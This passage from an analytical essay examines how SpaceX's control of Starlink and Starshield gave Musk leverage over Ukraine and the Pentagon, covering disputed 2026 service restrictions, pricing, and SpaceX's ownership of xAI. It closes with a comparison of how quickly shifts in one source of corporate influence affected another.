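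The Ukrainian government responded by trying to keep Musk on its side. Fedorov publicly expressed trust in Starlink that November, and Ukraine kept adding terminals, having received more than 50,000 by April 2025. Other governments became more careful. Taiwan began developing its own satellite network, and advisers to Italy's president wanted a guarantee that nobody could shut the service down. A supplier that uses a customer's dependence may gain more influence over that customer, who has no alternative, while making other customers less willing to depend on it.

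### What the Pentagon's contracts changed

Musk was under no military contract when he refused the Crimea request. The US Air Force secretary concluded that future contracts should state more explicitly that the military might use what it buys in war (Fortune, 2023). The Pentagon's first contract for Starlink in Ukraine ran from June 2023 to May 2024 and was worth $23 million (The Japan Times, 2024). In December 2024, another contract gave 2,500 more Ukrainian terminals access to Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, bringing the total to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield*, 2024).

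These contracts brought SpaceX money, but they were also supposed to take a decision away from Musk. Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon* reports Isaacson as saying that Musk handed over some equipment and services so that the US military would control the terms of use and the areas where the service worked. If so, the government should have been clearly responsible for a later restriction on Starshield.

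In October 2026 it was anything but plain. On the night of the 14th, Ukrainian drone operators began losing contact with drones that used Starshield. They later found that the terminals stopped working above about 160 km/h. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit came without warning, cost some units drones worth millions of dollars, and lasted a week. Accounts of who ordered it conflict:

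- Reuters' sources said that the order came from inside the White House, as Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, reported.
- The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Musk ordered it, according to The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military*. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* has a similar account.
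- Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide any limits (DNA India's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink slowdown that disrupted Ukraine drone operations*).
- Hegseth denied that the United States had cut Ukraine off and said that Starlink could make such decisions itself, according to *Musk personally ordered restriction on Starlink operations in Ukraine*.

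President Trump said he thought neither he nor Musk was responsible. More than one of these accounts could be partly true, since the Journal also reported that Musk and Trump had discussed the matter beforehand. Both men were reportedly unhappy about Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries. If each wanted the limit and either could have stopped it, there is no sensible way to say what share of the decision was Musk's.

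An investigation might establish who gave the order. The Pentagon's inspector general declined senators' request for one, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has asked for the relevant documents to be kept, according to UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026). The contract expires in mid-2027, so Ukraine has to negotiate a new one without knowing whose decision it needs to guard against.

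The contracts also cover only a small part of Ukraine's dependence. Minval Politika's *Украина нарушила запрет Маска*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, reports that Starshield accounts for under 1% of the terminals at the front. Nearly all the others use ordinary Starlink, where SpaceX sets the terms. SpaceX can also use that control in Ukraine's favour. When Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its drones in early 2026, Ukraine asked Musk for help, and within a week terminals in Ukraine lost their connection when moving faster than 72 km/h.

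SpaceX most clearly turned military dependence into money in its dealings with the Pentagon. During the war with Iran, the company persuaded the Pentagon to pay about $25,000 a month for each Starshield connection, up from about $5,000, according to *Компанія Маска SpaceX домоглася п’ятикратного підвищення вартості Starlink для Пентагону*, a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report. The dispute was over attack drones that cost around $30,000 each and used the connection for minutes or hours. Pentagon officials objected that the higher price was meant for aircraft, but they paid it while they were stepping up strikes on Iran. The higher price nearly doubled the cost of each drone.

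### SpaceX and xAI under one owner

A report on the OpenAI trial, carried by TechYes (2026), describes xAI as "now owned by Musk's SpaceX". SpaceX therefore has a leading AI developer as well as satellites, defence contracts and Musk's role in Project Meridian. An analyst could easily count all of this as the influence of an AI developer.

The sources are still distinct, though. The Pentagon could drop Grok and use the other models on its portal, but it has no comparable replacement for Starlink. SpaceX's purchase of xAI didn't make Grok harder to replace, so an analyst who gave xAI a high military score because of SpaceX's satellites would be mistaking dependence on Starlink for dependence on Grok.

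Common ownership could still connect the sources in two ways. First, SpaceX can spend Starlink's revenue on xAI's chips without having to persuade outside investors that Grok is a good investment. The consulting firm Novaspace estimated that revenue at $9.8 billion for 2025. Second, an official who is thinking of dropping Grok may worry about how Musk will respond in the next negotiation over satellites. Robert Art called this kind of bargaining "linkage".

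Musk has linked his businesses to a political quarrel at least once. During a public dispute with Trump in 2025, he threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to consider whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. Trump also threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. A government can therefore make this kind of threat too, and it has more to threaten when an owner's companies hold many government contracts.

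Musk could have made such threats before SpaceX bought xAI, because he already controlled both companies. The purchase probably matters more for money than for bargaining. To find out whether it combined the sources of influence, a researcher would need to check whether the Pentagon now favors Grok over an equally good model from a company with no satellites. If it doesn't, the purchase has only put separate sources under one company.

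The comparison between Starlink and AI models also has a technical limit. SpaceX runs its network continuously and can change a speed limit overnight, whereas Anthropic had no such control over Claude on military systems. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has control much closer to SpaceX's, so where a model runs may affect its developer's military influence as much as how good the model is.

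### How quickly one source affected another

The three events indicate roughly how long a change in one source takes to affect another, which the model of Tarn's finances did not establish.

| Starting point | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | Most of the staff threaten to leave | 3 days |
| | Altman returns and most of the directors go | 5 days |
| DeepSeek releases R1 | Nvidia's record loss | 7 days |
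| | Italy and Australia impose restrictions | About 2 weeks |
| Starlink becomes active in Ukraine | The army depends on it in a major offensive | About 7 months |
| | The Pentagon starts paying for it | About 16 months |

The quickest changes needed only a decision. Employees can sign a letter and investors can sell shares within a minute, and a regulator can ban an app without building anything. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink grew more slowly because somebody had to buy the terminals, ship them to the front and train soldiers to use them. The Pentagon then took longer still to agree a contract, and replacing Claude on military systems also took it months. To estimate how long a limit on one source will hold, a regulator could first ask whether the developer can get round it with a few decisions or would need new equipment and contracts.

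These times may not be typical, because all three events are famous for their dramatic consequences. Suppose that, of 100 sudden changes in a developer's sources, 10 quickly affect another source and 90 don't. If newspapers cover all 10 dramatic cases and only 5 of the other 90, two-thirds of the cases they report will involve a rapid effect, although the true figure is one in ten. DeepSeek's release of V3 is an example of a change with little immediate effect. V3 came out a month before Nvidia's shares fell, and the market hardly reacted to it, even though it had the low training cost that later alarmed so many people.
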